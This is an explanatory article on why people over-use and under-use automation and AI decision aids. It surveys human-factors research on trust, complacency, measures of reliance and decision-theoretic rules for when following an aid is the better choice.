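# Reliance on automation: why people over-use and under-use decision aids

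## What it means to rely on automation, and how it is measured

A person relies on automation when they let a machine do or decide something they could have done or decided themselves. Pilots rely on autopilots, doctors on software that reads scans, and drivers on navigation apps. Because both machines and people make mistakes, a person can err either by following a machine that is wrong or by rejecting help that would have improved the result. Researchers in human factors, a field that draws on psychology and engineering to understand how people work with equipment, have studied both errors for decades, at first mainly in cockpits and control rooms and now also with AI systems.

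A driver is following a navigation app to an unfamiliar town. The app's map is out of date, so it gives no instruction at a new motorway exit, and the driver, relying on the app, misses the exit even though an overhead sign names the town. This is an omission error, in which a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. Later the app tells the driver to turn left into a street that has since become one-way, and the driver turns in past a no-entry sign. This is a commission error, in which a person acts on wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. In both cases the driver could have checked the app against the sign, a step that researchers call verification. They call the tendency behind both errors automation bias, which means using an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. Annoyed by these errors, the driver might then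 under-use the app, ignoring its correct report of a closed bridge and losing an hour.

### Kinds of automation, and use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. In a car, for example, a lamp that lights when tyre pressure drops only alerts the driver. A display reading "slow puncture, rear left" diagnoses the problem, advice to stop at the next garage recommends an action, and a car that slows down and steers itself onto the hard shoulder carries the action out. A driver can check the lamp by looking at the tyre, but checking the advice to stop means considering the measurement, the diagnosis and whether stopping makes sense on that road.

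A decision aid, in the usual sense, warns, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the decision, so relying on it means acting on its output. When the machine itself acts, relying on it means leaving it switched on, and often also turning one's attention to something else. Reliance can be partial, as when a pilot steers by hand while the autopilot holds the altitude. Lee and See acknowledge that they treat reliance as all-or-nothing only to simplify the discussion.

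In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley published the classification that later writers still use. They defined "use" as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and they named false alarms as its common cause. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. For example, a haulage firm would be abusing automation if it fitted its lorries with a navigation system meant for cars and forbade drivers to leave the route. This would also produce some misuse.

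Lee and See give real cases of the two operator failures. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See use "misuse" for inadvertent violations of the automation's assumptions, so the term does not imply blame. Recent work with AI mostly calls the two failures "over-reliance" and "under-reliance".

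### Why trust and reliance are different things

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and they link it to trust using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit.

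Trusting a system and intending to use it do not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than doing the job by hand. People also rely on systems they do not much trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do among the reasons. An employer's instructions would be another.

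People's ratings of their trust in an aid, or their reliance on it, only partly match how often they follow its advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) found correlations of 0.59 and 0.67, in two groups, between people's ratings of their trust in an aid and how often they complied with it. Squaring those figures shows that the two measures shared between a third and a half of their variation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a weaker link for advice from an AI system. The correlation between how much people said they relied on the system and how often they took its recommendation was 0.425, which means the measures shared about 18 per cent of their variation.

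Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it from questionnaires, behaviour or bodily signals, according to Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. A study that reports a change in "trust" may therefore have measured how people felt or what they did. Kohn and colleagues also complain that newcomers to the field tend to write their own questionnaires without validating them.

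### Watching people use automation

Where automation runs continuously, researchers can record how long people leave it on, how often they take over and how closely they watch it. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulator with a car that kept its own lane and speed along 33 kilometres of motorway. The drivers could watch YouTube videos but remained responsible for safety, and eight times in each drive they rated their trust aloud from 1 to 7. In a drive with heavy rain, small swerves and money at stake, they reported less trust, took manual control more often and monitored more than in a calm drive. The measures diverged when the automation failed and the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Monitoring rose as the swerving began and fell back as soon as it ended. Trust also dropped at once but took time to recover, which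 the monitoring data alone would not have shown.

The swerves also illustrate the most common test for over-reliance on automation that normally works, in which researchers make the automation fail and record who notices and how soon. A missed failure does not by itself show over-reliance, because the person may have been busy with something more urgent or the fault may have been hard for anyone to see. Comparison with people who do the same task by hand removes some of this doubt. Complacency means checking automation less often than a stated standard requires, so researchers cannot call someone complacent for rarely looking at a gauge until they have worked out how often it should be checked.

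People can respond to an alarm system by acting because an alarm sounds (compliance) or by holding back because none does (reliance on silence). *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) measured each as a percentage. Compliance was the share of bags flagged by the aid that the participant also rejected, and reliance on silence was the share of bags passed by the aid that the participant also passed. Neither measure accounts for whether the aid was right, so a participant with excellent eyesight and an excellent aid would score high on both without looking at the aid's output.

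### Four outcomes and two rates

When an aid gives advice on separate cases and the right answers are known, each decision falls into one of four categories. In an invented example, a person answers 200 yes-or-no questions with the help of an aid that is right on 160 of them.

| | Person's answer matches the advice | Person's answer goes against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 128 | 32 (under-reliance) | 160 |
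| Advice wrong | 18 (over-reliance) | 22 | 40 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the person followed, here 18 out of 40, or 45 per cent. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that the person rejected, here 32 out of 160, or 20 per cent. Because the rates have different denominators, the higher rate does not always correspond to more errors. In this example, the person made 32 errors by rejecting right advice and 18 by following wrong advice. The person gave 150 right answers, or 75 per cent. Following the aid every time would have produced 80 per cent right answers and an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent.

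In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right in 75 per cent of cases. People who saw only its overall verdict followed 56 per cent of the wrong advice and rejected 32 per cent of the right advice. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data, each with an explanation. They followed 65 per cent of the wrong advice and rejected 23 per cent of the right advice. The two rates show that people in the second group were simply more likely to agree with the AI. This raised accuracy from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent because the advice was usually right, and the accuracy figures alone would have looked like better judgement. Both groups would have been more accurate, at 75 per cent, if they had always followed the advice.

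### Why agreement is not yet over-reliance

In the used-car experiment, participants saw the listing and the advice together and gave a single answer. Some of those who "followed" a wrong verdict would have made the same mistake without the aid, and it is impossible to tell from the data how many. To find out, researchers have people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, saw an AI system's diagnosis and could then revise their own. The researchers counted a case as evidence about reliance only if the first answer and the advice differed, because when the two match, the person may have relied on the aid or may just have agreed with it.

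Suppose the person with the 200 questions had also given a first answer to each one, and never changed an answer that matched the aid's. The same totals could then break down as follows.

| Advice | Person's first answer | Cases | Final answer matches the advice | Final answer goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 112 | 112 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | 28 | 6 | 22 |
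| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Of the 18 apparent cases of over-reliance, 12 were mistakes the person had made before seeing any advice. When the person and the aid disagreed, the person followed wrong advice in 6 of 28 cases (21 per cent) and rejected right advice in 32 of 48 (67 per cent). The person at first seemed too ready to follow the aid, but now seems to rely too much on their own opinion. Researchers usually report the complements of these two figures. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right (here 33 per cent), and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong (79 per cent).

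The invented person is close to the average person in a large body of data. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time, and when it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time.

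The way researchers treat agreement can thus reverse a finding, and their methods differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. Although twenty used the design with two answers, ten of the 22 scored reliance only by whether the advice and the final answer were correct, as in the smaller table. Another ten counted only disagreements, and the remaining two used a scheme that covers every combination, including the one in which a person and an aid are wrong together. Including that case has some merit, because an aid that confirms a wrong first answer may stop the person from finding the mistake, and a count of disagreements omits this harm.

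Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also exclude cases of agreement, defining the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. In the example, that is 22 out of 76, or 29 per cent. Over-reliance is a level above the one that an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information would choose, and under-reliance is a level below it. A single wrong answer is therefore not enough to show either.

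The two-answer design is somewhat unrealistic. Few drivers write down their own route before looking at the app, and committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to give it up, in which case the experiments understate how far people follow aids in ordinary life. Reliance on chatbots is even harder to classify because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a chatbot's answer can be partly correct, or concern a matter of taste or personal life with no answer key. If a user copies four sound paragraphs and one invented fact, no single box in the table fits. Some cases are still clear, such as the lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

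Parasuraman and Riley named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether people use automation at all. They warned that these factors interact and that people differ so much that prediction is difficult. Riley had earlier put such factors into a model. Parasuraman and Riley also held that monitoring depends on workload, on how reliable and consistent the automation is, and on how conspicuously it displays its own state. Researchers have also studied task complexity, fatigue, the user's experience and self-confidence, and the kind of error the aid makes, since false alarms and missed problems change people's behaviour in different ways.

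## When following an aid is the right choice

Whether someone relies too much or too little on an aid depends on what they should have done with the information they had. When a person and an aid disagree, the best choice is the answer more likely to be right, given everything the person knows about the case and how often the aid errs. If one of the two possible mistakes would be worse than the other, the person should take that into account too.

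### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a person judges 1,000 cases with two possible answers and gets 80 per cent right, while an aid gets 90 per cent right. Their errors are independent, so the cases the aid gets wrong are no harder for the person than the rest.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Aid wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The person and the aid disagree in 260 cases, and the aid is right in 180 of them, or 69 per cent. A person who cannot tell easy cases from hard ones should therefore always follow the aid, which would reduce their errors from 200 to 100. Doing so would correct 180 mistakes and introduce 80 new ones. Anyone who reviewed only those 80 cases would see a person giving up a correct answer because of bad advice.

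Most people can tell some easy cases from hard ones. Suppose a person is 98 per cent sure of the answer in each of 1,000 cases, and is right that often. An aid that is 90 per cent accurate is right in 18 of the 20 cases the person gets wrong, and wrong in 98 of the 980 the person gets right. The aid is therefore right in only 18 of 116 disagreements, or about 16 per cent, and the person should override it. When errors are independent and the aid is equally accurate for both answers, the break-even point is the aid's own accuracy, so this person should override the aid whenever they are more than 90 per cent sure. This applies only if the confidence is justified. Someone who feels 98 per cent sure but is right in only 85 per cent of such cases should still follow the aid.

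A person who uses both rules can outperform the aid. Suppose the person is 98 per cent sure in 500 of the original 1,000 cases and 62 per cent sure in the other 500, which still makes 800 right answers.

| Person's confidence | Cases | Disagreements | Aid right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 per cent | 500 | 58 | 9 | 49 |
| 62 per cent | 500 | 202 | 171 | 31 |

If the person overrides the aid in the first group and follows it in the second, they make 60 errors, compared with 100 for the aid alone and 200 for the person alone. They still follow wrong advice 31 times and reject right advice 9 times. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a traditional scheme that considers only whether the advice was correct, so the 31 cases would be classed as over-reliance and the 9 as under-reliance. But the person could not have chosen better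 in any of these 40 cases with the information available.

Following an aid can be right even when its advice is probably wrong, if ignoring it risks a much more expensive mistake. Suppose an aid flags a brake part as cracked, but an inspector is 98 per cent sure that it is sound. Taking both judgements into account, the chance of a crack is about 16 per cent. If shipping a cracked part costs £5,000 and scrapping a sound one costs £50, then on average shipping this part costs nearly £800 and scrapping it costs £42, so the inspector should scrap it.

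The arithmetic also changes if the person and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both work from the same blurred photograph. Suppose both are wrong in 60 of the 1,000 cases instead of 20, while each one's overall accuracy stays the same. They then disagree in only 180 cases, and the aid is right in 140 of these, or 78 per cent, so the person has less reason to override it. But agreement becomes less reassuring, because only 93 per cent of the shared answers are right, compared with 97 per cent when the errors were independent.

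*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes three ways people can fail to apply the rule. An operator may not realise that there is a choice between automated and manual methods, may misjudge how well each would work, or may knowingly choose the worse one. Telling people how accurate an aid is can help only with the second problem.

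### When a check is worth its cost

A person can also check the advice before acting on it, which is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a clerk uses software that reads amounts from invoices, a misread amount costs £200 to fix, and a check takes £1 of the clerk's time. If the software misreads 1 per cent of invoices, skipping a check costs £2 on average, so the clerk should check. If it misreads one in 1,000, skipping a check costs 20p on average, so the clerk should not check. A smudged invoice with a 5 per cent chance of error is worth checking even if the software is accurate overall.

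This assumes that a check always finds the error. If the clerk catches only 40 per cent of misreadings, checking an ordinary invoice with a 1 per cent chance of error saves 80p on average, so the check is no longer worth the £1 it costs. Checking also takes time away from other tasks, and for a pilot or a nurse this may be its main disadvantage.

People's checking does vary with the aid's accuracy, as the rule requires. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people checked an aid's output more often when the aid performed worse, and more often acted on it without checking when the aid performed better. Schuler then ran an experiment with five levels of aid performance and 25 people at each. Participants tracked a moving target while an aid helped them look for threats in images, and checking the aid's output took attention away from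 the tracking. As they gained experience, their behaviour moved towards a strategy that Schuler had calculated to be optimal, though Schuler writes that the strategy needs more testing. Across the studies, participants gave up some accuracy in finding threats to spend more attention on tracking. They did this to improve their overall performance, though it could look like over-reliance to someone who considered only the missed threats.

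### How far advice should move a threshold

Advice can also change how much evidence a person needs before giving an answer. Signal detection theory describes this for tasks with ambiguous evidence, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image. The strength of the evidence varies from case to case. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average strength in cases where the correct answer is "yes" and in cases where it is "no". A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing, and a d′ of 5 means they are nearly perfect. The person answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. They should lower that threshold when the aid answers "yes" and raise it when the aid answers "no".

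The best threshold follows from a formula in *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement. If p is the probability of a "yes" case once the person knows the aid's answer, and both mistakes cost the same, then

c\* = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where c\* is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. For a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid that is right 93 per cent of the time for both answers, the threshold should be 1.3 standard deviations below the midpoint after a "yes" and 1.3 above it after a "no", a total shift of 2.6. This is the break-even rule again, because at those thresholds the person overrides the aid only when the evidence alone makes them more than 93 per cent sure.

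Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested people under almost exactly these conditions. In three experiments with 113 participants, mostly students, each person judged whether pictures of random dots contained more blue or more orange, when the true proportions were 52 to 48. After practising both with and without an aid, they judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with the aid. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, and a message after every picture showed whether their answer was correct.

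The aid raised accuracy from about 84 per cent to about 90 per cent, but copying it every time would have given 93 per cent, and setting the best thresholds about 95. The participants moved their thresholds in the direction of the advice by a total of 1.26 to 1.33 standard deviations in the three experiments, about half the optimal shift. This means they overrode the aid when the picture alone made them roughly 78 per cent sure. In two of the experiments the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence. An ideal user would have taken this number into account, but the participants gained no more from the aid with it than without it. Awarding points for correct answers did not help either.

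It is less clear how participants combined their own judgements with the aid's. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models. Participants' sensitivity was closest to that predicted by a model in which a person settles disagreements at random, deferring to the aid with a probability equal to its average accuracy. But people who did this would have shown far larger threshold shifts than the participants did, so the model does not describe their method. The shortfall appeared in all three experiments, and with accurate aids it is a form of under-reliance. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract on the same kind of task, describes this as a general tendency to disregard the advice of imperfect aids even when it might help.

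In a later experiment, reported in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the aid's reliability. Aids that were right 85 or 96 per cent of the time improved people's performance. With a 60 per cent aid, people came closer to the best performance possible with that aid, but not because they used it more skilfully. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), explains that the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, so someone who gives all advice too little weight loses little when the advice is poor.

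### How much reliance errors cost

A person can follow an aid as often as they should and still follow it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separately measure the payoff people lose by relying on the aid too much or too little and the payoff they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Both losses are measured against an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely the person's first answer and the aid's answer are to be right in each case and chooses between them.

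In the example of 1,000 cases above, the person can get at most 940 right, by following the aid in 202 of the 260 disagreements. Suppose a less careful person follows it in 130 disagreements, chosen at random, and gets 850 right. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the aid only 130 times would do so only in the doubtful cases and get 890 right. Of the 90 lost answers, 50 are due to following the aid too seldom and 40 to following it in the wrong places. Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. They express both as multiples of the ideal's gain over always going with the person or the aid, whichever is better overall. Here that gain is 40 answers.

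They developed this method partly to resolve an apparent contradiction. Teams of people and AI systems often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. Yet researchers who classify the errors find that most come from accepting wrong advice, and so report over-reliance. Both can be true because a person who follows a good aid nearly every time will make most of their errors by accepting its wrong advice, but may still do worse than the aid by occasionally rejecting correct advice.

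Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with help from an AI that was consistently better at the task. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little over copying the AI, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI together do better than the AI alone. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people assessed whether defendants would be re-arrested, and they did better when they gave a probability than when they answered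 yes or no.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how well anyone could have known which cases the AI would get wrong. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed the ideal decision-maker could learn the recorded outcomes from the cases, which sets the standard too high. They repeated the analysis with a coarser description of the cases, which sets the standard too low, and reached the same conclusions.

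### Is it complacent to check rarely?

The checking rule determines how often a person should look at automation that runs continuously. Suppose each look takes 1 unit of effort, the automation fails once in 500 minutes on average, and each minute of unnoticed failure does as much harm as 10 units of effort. If the person looks every T minutes, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so the effort and harm together average 1/T + T/100 units per minute. This total is lowest when T is 10. If the automation fails a hundred times less often, the best interval is 100 minutes. A person on that schedule will take 50 minutes on average to notice a failure, and will probably seem negligent to accident investigators even though the schedule is the best one.

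Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people who rarely check reliable automation may be behaving rationally. Even an operator who checks at the best possible intervals will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not show that the operator checked too seldom. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacent", which they said serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the system's design. The aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance quotes this passage in its article *Complacency*.

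More reliable automation does not always call for less frequent monitoring. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) calculated the efficiency of different ways of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. In their model, the automation's reliability did not change the best pattern of looking. When they applied the model to earlier data, people whose automation had constant reliability had monitored less efficiently than the others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

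Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that complacency is a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. Saying that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent replaces one label with another and identifies nothing to measure. No evidence could refute the explanation, because people treat the missed failure itself as proof of complacency, and they then apply the explanation to situations nobody has studied. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers describe what people do and spend less effort inferring their states of mind.

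Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the related concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). They cited many experiments that measure these through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the better answer for complacency in 2010. They defined it as checking less often than a standard requires, with a visible effect on performance. By this definition, a person who checks often enough and still misses a failure is not complacent, so evidence can refute the claim that someone was complacent.

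The definition still depends on the choice of standard. Some experimenters require participants to check everything, which is easy to score but can demand more checks than the cost rule does. In most accident investigations, nobody has calculated any standard, so Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance summarises, suggested that investigators ask whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. Better information may help someone who underestimated the chance of a failure, but someone who knew the chance and decided a check took too much effort may need an easier one.

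### Do aids stop helping below 70 per cent?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007 that an aid has to be right about 70 per cent of the time to be better than no aid. They compared people's performance with and without imperfect aids across sixteen studies and looked for the reliability at which the benefit disappeared. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), they included only studies whose participants had access to all the raw information that the aid used and knew from training or instructions that it could be wrong.

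Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the exercise more formally with 12 studies. Their estimate was 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 72. That range is too wide for a design limit, and it includes 50 per cent, the accuracy of a coin toss between two answers. They also looked for limits in the aids' detection rates, false alarm rates and share of valid alerts, but found no statistically reliable relationship between any of these and the benefit to users.

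A fixed limit is also doubtful in theory, because the value of an aid depends on how good the person is without it. Someone who would be right 55 per cent of the time alone can gain from a 65 per cent aid, but someone who is never less than 80 per cent sure should ignore it. A person who used aids perfectly would give a poor one no weight, so it would not harm them beyond the effort of attending to it. If people do worse with a poor aid than with none, part of the reason must be how they use it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, write that people depend less on automation as it becomes less reliable, but that below about 75 per cent they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it. The 70 per cent figure is therefore a rough average of how people have behaved in particular experiments.

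Even the reliability of a single aid can be hard to state. Rein and colleagues wanted a reliability limit to judge the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Most pairs of aircraft are never in danger, and the software correctly gives no warning about them. The software's reliability was above their 39 to 72 per cent range for the limit when they counted a large set of these pairs as correct answers, and below it when they counted none.

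## Trust: how it forms, falls and recovers, and how well it predicts use

To choose well between their own answer and an aid's, people need to know how often the aid is right. Few users know this, so they go by trust. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust and may lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust and may lead to disuse. Designers who accept this account try to correct trust and expect users' behaviour to follow, which works only if behaviour depends closely on trust.

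### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable it is. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it for that. A driver may trust a navigation app because it found the way on the last 20 trips (performance), because it uses live traffic reports (process) or because its makers designed it for cars (purpose). The app might have worked just as well for a lorry driver, who would still be wise to distrust it because it does not route around low bridges.

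People also infer one kind of information from another. A driver who sees the app avoid a traffic jam may conclude that it uses live reports. According to Lee and See, trust based on several kinds of information can be quite stable, while trust based on only one is fragile. A driver who knows only the app's record may stop trusting it after one missed exit, but a driver who also knows that its map is a year old can blame the map and keep trusting the app on older roads. Similarly, people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

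### Faults in a simulated dairy

Much of the evidence on how faults affect trust comes from a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. In two experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray let operators run the plant's pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Lee and See add that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one. This is reasonable, because an operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10 per cent too little.

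John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant in a 1992 experiment, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training runs and 50 experimental runs over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each run. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked. The experimenters introduced pump faults on runs 26 and 40, and trust fell sharply both times.

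Lee and Moray modelled trust on each run as a function of trust on the previous run, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In this kind of model, a fault has its largest effect immediately, but some of the effect carries over to later runs, so trust recovers gradually even if the automation then works perfectly. For example, if trust fell from 8 to 4 and the operator regained a quarter of the remaining loss on each run, trust would be 5 after one run, 5.75 after two and about 6.3 after three. If a fault persists, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

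Trust may also fail to recover fully after the automation improves. Lee and See suggest this is partly because an operator who has switched to manual control cannot see how well the automatic controller would now perform. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow. An operator who trusts the controller just enough to leave it on can see it work and trust it more, but one who trusts it slightly less may never turn it on and so have no reason to change their mind. A decision aid is easier to reassess because a person who rejects its advice can still find out whether it was right.

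Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with a reprogrammed plant and found that faults had relatively small effects on trust, and that later error-free runs could restore lost trust. The replication also cast doubt on Bonnie Muir's prediction that people would first find a machine predictable, then find it dependable and finally have faith in it. Muir and Moray had instead found that faith mattered most at the start, perhaps because operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before seeing it run. In Jieun Lee's experiments, dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. The first experiment had only 12 participants, so it is not conclusive, but it fits Lee and See's view that trust follows no fixed series of stages and depends on the information people have.

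### When trust exceeds self-confidence

An operator who distrusts a controller may still use it if they doubt that they can do better by hand. For his 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee ran four experiments with the pasteurisation plant to examine operators' trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Yang and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse is true.

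A simple logistic formula can illustrate this, although it is not the model that Lee fitted:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − C)))

P is the probability that the operator uses the automation, T is trust and C is self-confidence, both on a ten-point scale. The constant k determines how sharply people respond to the difference between T and C. If k is 1, an operator with a trust of 7 and a self-confidence of 5 has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88 per cent, of using the automation. If a fault then lowers trust to 4, the probability falls to 27 per cent.

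Lee's own model also followed changes over time and included each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control, which corresponded to their general attitude to automation. It accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how operators used the three controllers, but some of that is due to the biases, so trust and self-confidence alone explain less. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) similarly found that participants used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence, in two newer tasks: managing a simulated warehouse and detecting hostile ships. Lee and See report that a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way.

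Comparing trust with self-confidence is close to the best rule for choosing between two answers, but it works well only if both the trust and the self-confidence are accurate. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992), Lee and Moray report that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances impaired manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the rest stayed in manual even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators seem to have responded more readily to the machine's failings than to their own.

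### How single successes and failures change trust

Faults were rare in the pasteurisation experiments, so Yang and colleagues studied an aid that made mistakes regularly. Seventy-five people looked at a series of pictures and then took a 40-question memory test. For each question, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. With only two options, they could also tell whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

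| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One wrong recommendation cancelled out nearly three right ones. The aid made between 4 and 12 errors, so this was not only a first-failure effect, in which people respond especially poorly to the first error they see an aid make.

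People can lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success without overreacting. Suppose a person's trust is a running estimate of the aid's accuracy, and the aid has been right 8 times out of 10. Another success raises the estimate from 80 to about 82 per cent, while a failure lowers it to about 73 per cent. The failure has four times the effect because it is less expected. But a person who updated trust this way would lose more after an error by a 90 per cent aid than after one by a 70 per cent aid, and Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. Trust still reflected reliability in the end, because the better aids made fewer errors. After the last question, it averaged 57 for the 70 per cent aid, 74 for the 80 per cent aid and 82 for the 90 per cent aid.

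The effect of the final outcome is harder to justify. When a person's first answer was right and the aid contradicted it, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person gave in and by 3.7 if they kept their answer, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, and conclude that people partly forgive an error that does no harm. However, participants decided when to give in, so the two sets of cases may also have differed in other ways, such as how sure people were at the start. When the aid was right, the outcome made no significant difference, but trust rose more when the aid corrected a person's mistake than when it confirmed a right answer.

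In later work, trust has not always followed reliability so closely. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, answered three questions about trust on a seven-point scale, and then learned whether the recommendation was correct. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 wrong. Each participant saw one of two sets of cases, and both sets began with four correct recommendations. Average trust fell to about 3.5 at the fifth case, the first with a wrong recommendation. Participants had not yet received feedback on that case, so they were reacting to the content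 of the case and the advice. Over the whole sequence, trust declined in one set and stayed roughly level in the other, even though the AI was equally accurate in both.

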